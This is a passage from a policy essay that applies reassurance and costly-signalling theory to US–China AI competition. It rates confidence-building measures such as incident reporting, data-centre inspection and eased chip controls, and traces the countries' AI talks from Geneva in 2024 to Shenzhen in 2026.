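(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.44 ≈ 0.82

B now expects 3.27 from restraint and 2.82 from racing, so it holds back. If B had expected the gesture and A hadn't made it, B's confidence would have fallen to 43%.

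The same gesture does much less for a state that starts out more suspicious.

| B's confidence beforehand | After one gesture | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 82% | 93% |
| 40% | 67% | 86% |
| 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 25% | 50% |

This supports Osgood's advice to keep making gestures even if the rival doesn't reciprocate, since a rival at 25% needs two gestures before it will show restraint. The last column is optimistic, however, because it treats the second gesture as independent evidence, and an expansionist state that has faked one gesture will probably fake another.

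In the standard model of reassurance, built by the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000), reassurance depends on whether trustworthy states will take greater risks than untrustworthy ones to get mutual cooperation. Security seekers are more willing to make such a gesture because they don't want to take advantage of the rival. Both types lose if the rival takes advantage of them, but an expansionist state that cooperates also gives up a chance to do the same to the rival.

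Charles Glaser applies similar reasoning to military restraint. A state can cut its offensive forces or invest in defensive ones, and an aggressor gives up more by doing either than a state with no plans to attack. He also argues that for a state unsure of its rival's motives, restraint may be less risky than starting a spiral with a rival that might be peaceful.

But a peaceful state may need those forces too. Evan Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that actions which reveal good motives often leave a state more exposed to attack. If the gesture is small enough to be safe, an aggressor can make it too, so it proves little. Where defence has the advantage, even aggressors buy defensive arms, so a peaceful state still has to make a large concession to show that it is different. Montgomery thinks a state can reveal its motives safely only when others can tell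 offensive from defensive arms and neither offence nor defence has the advantage. AI fails the first condition, so reassurance with AI will usually be either risky or unconvincing.

Kydd's answer is to have the two states cooperate on a lesser issue before the main one. The simple payoffs in Yoder and Haynes's version of his model (*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, 2020) can be used to calculate how large the first issue has to be. If each state is 25% confident that the other is peaceful, the first issue must matter at least half as much as the main one, or expansionist states will cooperate just to win trust. But it must not matter more than the main issue, or peaceful states won't take the risk. At 10% confidence, the range shrinks to between 20% and 25% of the main issue's importance. A suitable first step always exists in this model, but it becomes easier to miss as the two sides'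 distrust grows.

Yoder and Haynes also had people play the game in a laboratory. Medium-sized first steps worked best, as Kydd predicted, but the effect was much smaller than in the theory. Peaceful pairs still often ended up competing, and low initial trust was a bigger obstacle than Kydd had claimed.

### Six measures for AI

Reassuring a rival about AI could be worthwhile even if the rival's fears are mistaken. In Perry World House's 2025 collection on the AGI race, Karl Mueller points out that a government might attack a rival's AGI project because it believes the project will soon let the rival disarm it. James Fearon argues in the same collection that AGI would not make such a disarming strike reliable. If he is right, a government could start a war over a danger that doesn't exist, and more openness might prevent that war.

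Six measures come up often. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Measure | Cost to a cheat | Visibility to the rival | Risk to the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed language | Low | High | Low |
| Limits on military autonomy | High if it complies, low if it cheats secretly | Low | Moderate |
| Incident reporting | Low | Partial | Low to moderate |
| Shared safety research | Low | High | Low to moderate |
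| Inspection of data centres | High | High for hardware, low for its use | High |
| Eased chip controls | High | High | High |

An American president could stop talking about winning the AI race, as Kennedy stopped describing the Soviet Union as a hopeless enemy. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, so the change might lose a president few votes. By Bowen's reasoning, that small political risk would also make the change less convincing to a rival.

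Kennedy's speech worked better because it came with a promise. The closest AI equivalent might be a pledge not to start a government crash programme for AGI as long as no other country does. Washington would have nothing to cancel, since it has no such programme, and a large violation would be hard to hide. But American companies would continue their own AI work, and Beijing might see it as part of the government's effort. Like Khrushchev in 1960, Washington would be giving up something that wasn't its rival's main worry.

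**Limits on military autonomy.** A state could promise that a person will approve every attack by an AI-controlled weapon. Outsiders would struggle to check this, because the difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be a few lines of software. Bunn praises a narrower American commitment under Biden, that a human would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Few governments would want a machine to make that decision, so the commitment is safe to offer but reveals little about a state's ambitions, although it could still prevent a disaster.

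In the Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" that would set standards for military systems, such as verifiable watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might comply to keep government customers and access to markets. A state could still cheat by running an unmarked system, so the standard would work best for equipment that its rival can capture, buy or inspect.

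**Incident reporting.** Governments could tell each other when an AI system malfunctions in a way that might look like an attack, which is the danger Xiao Qian described. A dishonest government could report trivial faults and conceal serious ones. But its rival will notice some incidents itself and can compare them with the reports, so a long run of honest reports would give the rival some reason to trust it. The main risk is that a report reveals a weakness before anyone has fixed it.

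**Shared safety research** is easy to see and fairly safe, so even an expansionist state would gladly take part. Such a state might even gain from it, because a method that makes AI easier to control can also make it more useful to an army. The best argument for sharing is that it reduces the chance of an accident that would hurt everyone, whether or not it builds trust.

Inspecting data centres is the closest AI equivalent to the INF Treaty, under which American inspectors lived near a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors near an American one. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, but they would have much more difficulty telling what the chips are computing, because the same machines can switch from training a chatbot to training a targeting system within a day.

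Vaynman and Volpe place AI in what they call an arms-control "dead zone". Because AI is dual-use, a thorough inspection would expose commercial as well as military secrets. Gorbachev could order his factories to admit inspectors, but most large American data centres belong to companies that would resist.

A trial at a single site would be easier. China could open one of the state-run centres where local governments have pooled advanced chips, and the United States could open part of a national laboratory. Opening these sites would reveal very little about undeclared ones. But Wheeler and colleagues argue that Gorbachev's acceptance of inspectors mattered partly because it made him vulnerable. A Chinese or American leader who let the rival's engineers into a working data centre would also accept some vulnerability.

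**Easing chip controls** could be the strongest American signal of the six, because a United States bent on dominance would be reluctant to give China more computing power. The 2025 chip sales were a poor test of this signal because of how the administration explained them.

Easing the controls is also hard to undo, because a country keeps the chips it has bought. Access to rented computing power in foreign data centres is easier to cut off, and the operator can partly monitor how customers use it. Allowing rental would therefore be a safer first concession than allowing chip sales, but the rule of November 2026 restricts this kind of access. Beijing might not value the offer much, since Washington could end the supply at any time, and Beijing has been trying to escape that dependence since 2013.

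No measure in the table is both safe and convincing, as Montgomery would expect. Osgood's method suggests combining the measures, starting with changed language and incident reports. A trial inspection in return for limited access to rented chips would follow only if the rival responded.

### If the rival really is expansionist

Supporters of the deterrence model would object that an expansionist China would welcome all of these measures. It would attend the research meetings, rent the chips, show inspectors a data centre that didn't matter, and keep building. A hostile state has good reason to cooperate while the stakes are low if this makes its rival careless when they are high. Nicholas Wheeler, whom Bidgood cites as a critic of Osgood, notes that nothing in GRIT ensures that a state which behaves well on small matters will do so on large ones, where the temptation is greater. This is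 a serious weakness for AI, because years of honest incident reports might count for little if one country came within months of AGI.

Supporters of a hard line can also cite the Gorbachev episode, because the weaker power made nearly all the concessions, and did so after a large American military build-up. By that reasoning, Washington should keep the chip controls and wait for Beijing to make an offer. Wheeler and colleagues accept that the failing Soviet economy mattered, but they argue that Gorbachev's main competitors for the leadership in 1985 would probably have chosen confrontation anyway. China's economy is also much stronger than the Soviet Union's was, so Beijing has less need to give way.

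The best protection against an expansionist rival is to keep the early steps small. In the worked model, a state that holds back while its rival races gets 0 instead of the 2 it would get by racing too. If its first step puts only a tenth of that at risk, it can lose at most 0.2, and a rival that takes advantage reveals its intentions early. Some gestures will go unanswered. The United States lost little when the Biden administration promised not to carry out anti-satellite missile tests that scatter debris in space. Scores of countries joined in, but by June 2023 Russia and China had not.

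It is also a mistake to refuse to count anything a rival does as evidence of peaceful intentions. In the early 1980s, some American officials took Soviet compliance with a treaty as a sign of hidden cheating. Allan Krass, an arms-control scholar, observed in 1985 that under this assumption verification could only lead to demands for more verification and deeper distrust. A government that thinks this way will treat a state that wants only security the same as one that wants to expand.

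Reagan avoided this from 1987 by saying in advance what would change his mind. He asked for a withdrawal from Afghanistan, freer emigration and religion, the release of certain dissidents, and more openness about Soviet security policy, and he noticed when Gorbachev began to meet these demands. Osgood had advised against specific demands because a tense rival would think them excessive, but Reagan's gave Gorbachev a way to be believed. Washington could likewise say what evidence would convince it that China has no secret AGI programme, and Beijing could say which American step would convince it that the chip controls are not meant to hold back its whole economy.

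## US–China talks on AI from 2024 to 2026

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, less than two weeks after Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". If talk of a race closes off cooperation, such agreements should have become harder to reach as that talk grew louder. The agreements are modest, though, and the two governments have often described the same meeting differently.

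### The experts who talked first

Researchers and former officials from the two countries discussed AI in unofficial talks, which diplomats call "track two", years before their governments did. Participants in such talks can explore ideas without committing anyone, and governments can use the ideas later without acknowledging where they came from.

In 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Tsinghua University centre where Xiao Qian works began a dialogue on AI and national security. The two sides later drew up a shared glossary of AI terms, which is useful because English readers can easily misread the Chinese term for AGI. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva twice in 2023.

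Scientists made the most far-reaching proposals through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings whose participants included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. For example, a system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, or help anyone build weapons of mass destruction.

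Specialists from both countries agreed on fairly specific limits while politicians talked about winning. But the people who attend such meetings already want cooperation and don't control armies or budgets. Nobody has shown that their proposals caused the official agreements that followed, although those agreements covered some of the same subjects.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and their diplomats met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both governments called the meeting constructive. The United States said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and China said it had objected sternly to American restrictions on its AI industry. The two governments issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

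On the day of the Geneva talks, the Biden administration announced higher tariffs on Chinese goods, including a doubling of the rate on semiconductors to 50%, but China did not walk out. By the end of that summer, each country had also co-sponsored a non-binding UN General Assembly resolution on AI that the other had drafted.

A second round of the Geneva talks never took place. The American election and change of government are enough to explain this, so there is little reason to blame race rhetoric. Beijing does sometimes break off talks in protest, as it did in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control discussions, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

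In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which was the most specific result of the talks under Biden. They also said that both countries should develop military AI prudently. Both governments included the nuclear statement in their accounts, unlike the complaints in Geneva. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment for their own weapons in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. Biden had two months left in office, and his administration issued new chip controls sixteen days after the meeting.

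### Beijing, May 2026

According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 to build a constructive relationship of "strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity, and Xi would visit Washington that autumn.

The formula does not mention AI. It commits neither government to any particular act, so neither can check whether the other is keeping to it. It left officials room to define its terms, and they have been adjusting it since. By September China's version was based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", with "respect" newly added. The title of the White House's September announcement, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), still includes only the original two terms.

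Three weeks after the Beijing summit, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about Western claims that the global AI race had become a contest between China and the United States. Spokeswoman Mao Ning rejected that narrative, saying that AI is not the preserve of great powers and should not slide into confrontation. She pointed instead to the international AI conference that China was about to host.

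### Washington, September 2026

The AI agreements of September 2026 came out of a trade negotiation. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes exchanges on economic and trade issues, then adds in its final sentence that the teams also discussed AI.

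Bessent then announced that the two sides had agreed on a formal mechanism, including an emergency hotline for AI safety incidents. When reporters asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun to confirm this on 24 September, he referred them to China's earlier statements on the trade talks and to the responsible departments. The commerce ministry said that day only that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Beijing confirmed the channel two days later, after Xi's state visit had ended. It may have waited so that the leaders could announce the news, or it may still have been deciding.

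The two governments published separate lists of results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their wording side by side, and the Chinese text also appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
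| **Subject** | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **New channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the White House also said the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry put it slightly differently, saying that it took the American position seriously and respected the American wording. China still uses "AI" in its own statements.

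The disagreement over the name could matter in an emergency. Someone who took "super intelligence incidents" literally might think the channel was only for systems far more capable than people, whereas Xiao Qian was worried about ordinary failures that a rival mistakes for an attack. The governments also haven't defined when the channel should be used. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would have to tell the other.

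The last item on the Chinese list, which has received less attention, is an agreement between the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". If an AI failure looked like an attack, officers might need this link more than the AI channel, but in September the memorandum had not yet been concluded.

Observers disagreed about how valuable this was. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), reposting a Manila Times story, described the visit as "marked more by pomp than substance". Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also saw no major breakthroughs, but valued the new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy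 Institute, said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI valuable for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

Kreps comes close to saying that race talk restricts cooperation. However, what governments say about AI is hard to separate from what they believe. If the US and China both expect AI to decide their economic and military standing, they would avoid deep commitments even if they never stated that expectation in public.

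### Shenzhen, November 2026

Over the next two months Beijing tried to tie the bilateral talks to global AI governance. On 28 September a reporter suggested that the new Dialogue looked like the American model of AI governance and asked whether China had changed its position. Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel, though China was willing to keep talking with Washington, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). In October Foreign Minister Wang Yi proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

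Officials were meanwhile discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of Trump's trip to Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific economic summit. The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) framed even these discussions as a race. Bessent said at a dinner in New York that he hoped to build a channel for reporting risks and to exchange standards for testing large models, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026). His remarks suggest that the channel agreed in September was not yet running in the second week of November. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

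On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the Commerce Department announced new limits on Chinese companies' access to chips in foreign data centres. The limits took effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting. Also on 16 November, Mao Ning of the Chinese foreign ministry was asked about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. She said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive circles.

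China's accounts of that meeting contain little about AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but published no deadline for it. In Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account, Trump asks for more cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The account keeps Trump's term in his remarks and uses "artificial intelligence" in Xi's.

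The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and called this one of the trip's major achievements. Neither Xinhua account mentions such an agreement.

China may have made the promise but stayed silent because it preferred not to publicise a limit on its armed forces. Or Bessent may have taken Xi's general line about human control, which Xi had also used in Washington, as a military commitment. In Lima, by contrast, both governments published the sentence on nuclear weapons. China can easily abandon a promise that only the US has reported, because it can deny having made it.

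Bessent's wording also varied during the interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring to "any military decisions", then to AI not being autonomous for "major military actions", and later to not launching a "major military operation" without a human. Under the first wording, a person would have to be involved each time a drone picked a target, while under the last, a commander could order an operation and leave every later choice to machines. Most of the difficult questions about autonomous weapons concern decisions that the first wording covers and the last does not.

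Trump also used the trip to reject global rules for AI. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control. Trump was directly refusing what Wang had proposed in October. But Xi's position carried little risk, because a government can safely call for global rules when it knows its rival will refuse them.

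In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. He saw no contradiction with the military promise, which he said had "nothing to do with competition".

### Which agreements were more than words

Most of what the United States and China have agreed about AI is cheap talk, meaning promises that a government loses nothing by making, whether or not it intends to keep them. None of the commitments is a treaty, and none has published penalties or inspections.

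| Commitment | Could the rival check it? | Public progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Geneva talks, May 2024** | Nothing to check | One round, no second |
| **Human control of nuclear use, November 2024** | Hardly, since command systems are secret | No announced follow-up |
| **AI Dialogue, September 2026** | Yes, each side knows whether the other attends | One exchange before the summit; AI discussed in Shenzhen, but no separate session announced |
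| **Incident channel, September 2026** | Partly, since a rival may detect incidents itself | No announced opening |
| **Military crisis memorandum, September 2026** | Yes, once there is a text and a working link | No announced signing |
| **Humans in military decisions, November 2026** | Hardly, since the difference may lie in software | Reported only by the American side |

The Shenzhen talks may have been the November exchange that both governments promised, but neither Bessent nor Xinhua called them a session of the Dialogue.

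In the worked model, a promise to keep humans in control should do little to change a rival's mind. Suppose B is 60% confident that A is a security seeker but needs to be two-thirds confident to hold back. If 95% of security seekers and 90% of expansionist states would make the promise, it raises B's confidence only to 61%. The two rates are close because generals in both kinds of state want to control their own weapons. The promise is still useful because it gives officers on both sides an argument against automating decisions that humans should make.

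The incident channel is different because, once working, it could produce evidence of each side's intentions. Suppose an American model causes an embarrassing failure that Chinese engineers have independently noticed, and that half of security seekers would report such a failure but only a quarter of expansionist states would. An honest report would then raise Beijing's confidence that the United States is a security seeker from 60% to 75%, enough for Beijing to hold back. Silence would lower it to 50%. An unused channel would therefore reduce trust, since each side would treat the other's silence as evidence of expansionist aims.

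The history of other hotlines is discouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The equipment worked, but Beijing didn't want to talk. An AI accident might be easier to discuss because the government that calls could be giving a warning rather than making a complaint. But it would also have to admit that one of its own systems, or a system belonging to one of its companies, had gone wrong.

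The steps that demanded more of the two governments in these years mostly lay outside the AI agreements. At the Washington summit they approved a plan to lower tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods, but the cuts are reciprocal and exclude anything strategic, so an expansionist state would accept them too. China's decision on 24 November to leave its minerals ban suspended, five days after the new chip rule took effect, looks more like a costly signal, because Beijing held back leverage it could have used. But it can reinstate the ban at any time, which weakens the signal.

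Beijing probably learned more from the American chip rule than from American promises. Anyone there who hoped the Dialogue meant a softer chip policy now has good reason to doubt it.

### Why the talks went on

The most obvious explanation is that both governments became afraid of AI accidents. By mid-September, fear of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the Washington summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). ABC News reports that officials were hearing at the time that an Anthropic researcher had resigned over safety and that another had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at 10%. Amodei and Altman had both announced that they were slowing their companies' work. In the week of the summit, OpenAI called for governments to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats, and the heads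 of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council.

The two sides' agreement on an incident channel is also consistent with fear as a motive, since people ask for such a channel when they expect incidents. A government that wanted only a friendly headline could have chosen student exchanges.

Trump complicates this account, because he had called the warnings "a hoax" eleven days before the White House announced the channel. Perhaps his officials were more worried than he was. Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen suggest that he was worried at least partly about hackers using Chinese models. He could fear such misuse by others and still want to race.

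Trade bargaining explains the timing better. The Treasury secretary and China's chief trade negotiator ran the AI talks, and AI first came up under the Trump administration's trade mechanism as one item on a long list. The September results also included tariff cuts, Chinese purchases of American coal and two giant pandas for Atlanta. Trump and Xi had planned four meetings in one year, and leaders who meet that often need things to announce. An AI dialogue is attractive because it sounds important and requires neither side to concede any market access.

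If this is the main explanation, AI cooperation should rise and fall with the trade truce. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought that chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington would test the thaw. The Geneva talks fit this explanation less well, since diplomats ran them and they took place on a day when Washington was raising tariffs.

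The remaining explanation is that rhetoric matters less than critics of the race narrative believe. Trump promised to beat China and then met with Xi. China's foreign ministry accused Americans of fear-mongering on 14 September, and less than two weeks later the Chinese government agreed to a dialogue with them. Each side apparently assumed that the other's speeches were partly meant for a domestic audience. New restrictions didn't stop the meetings either. American measures or accusations came within about three weeks of the Geneva, Lima, Washington and Shenzhen meetings, and each time China complained but didn't permanently quit the talks.

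This is strong evidence against the claim that race talk makes cooperation impossible. It is weaker evidence that race talk does no harm, because nothing the two countries have agreed to would slow AI development in either one. They can talk, report accidents and keep a human in the chain of command while building AI as fast as they can. The Soviet Union and the United States likewise set up their hotline in 1963 during an arms race and kept building missiles. Berkowitz similarly reads the September pact as Trump acknowledging that China is serious competition.

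So a narrower version of the thesis may still hold, in which race talk limits how deep an agreement can go. Trump's refusal of global rules fits this, and so does Bessent's care to say that the military promise did not affect the competition. He seems to have thought that a deal that did affect it would need defending at home. But deep agreements on AI would be hard to reach anyway, because neither side can see what the other's data centres are computing. The record doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from race talk and how much from the technology.

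Of the three explanations, trade bargaining best accounts for when the two governments acted, and fear of accidents best accounts for what they chose to discuss. Rhetoric had little effect, which explains why neither government refused to talk. None of the three explanations requires much trust between the governments, which may be why the talks started easily but have been slow to produce results.

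Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami, where they may also settle the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. Fear of accidents will look like the better explanation for the AI talks if the incident channel opens even though the truce fails. If both stall, AI was probably a bargaining chip. A crisis over Taiwan could end the talks first. Xi raised Taiwan with Trump in Shenzhen, and Beijing broke off nuclear talks over it in 2024.
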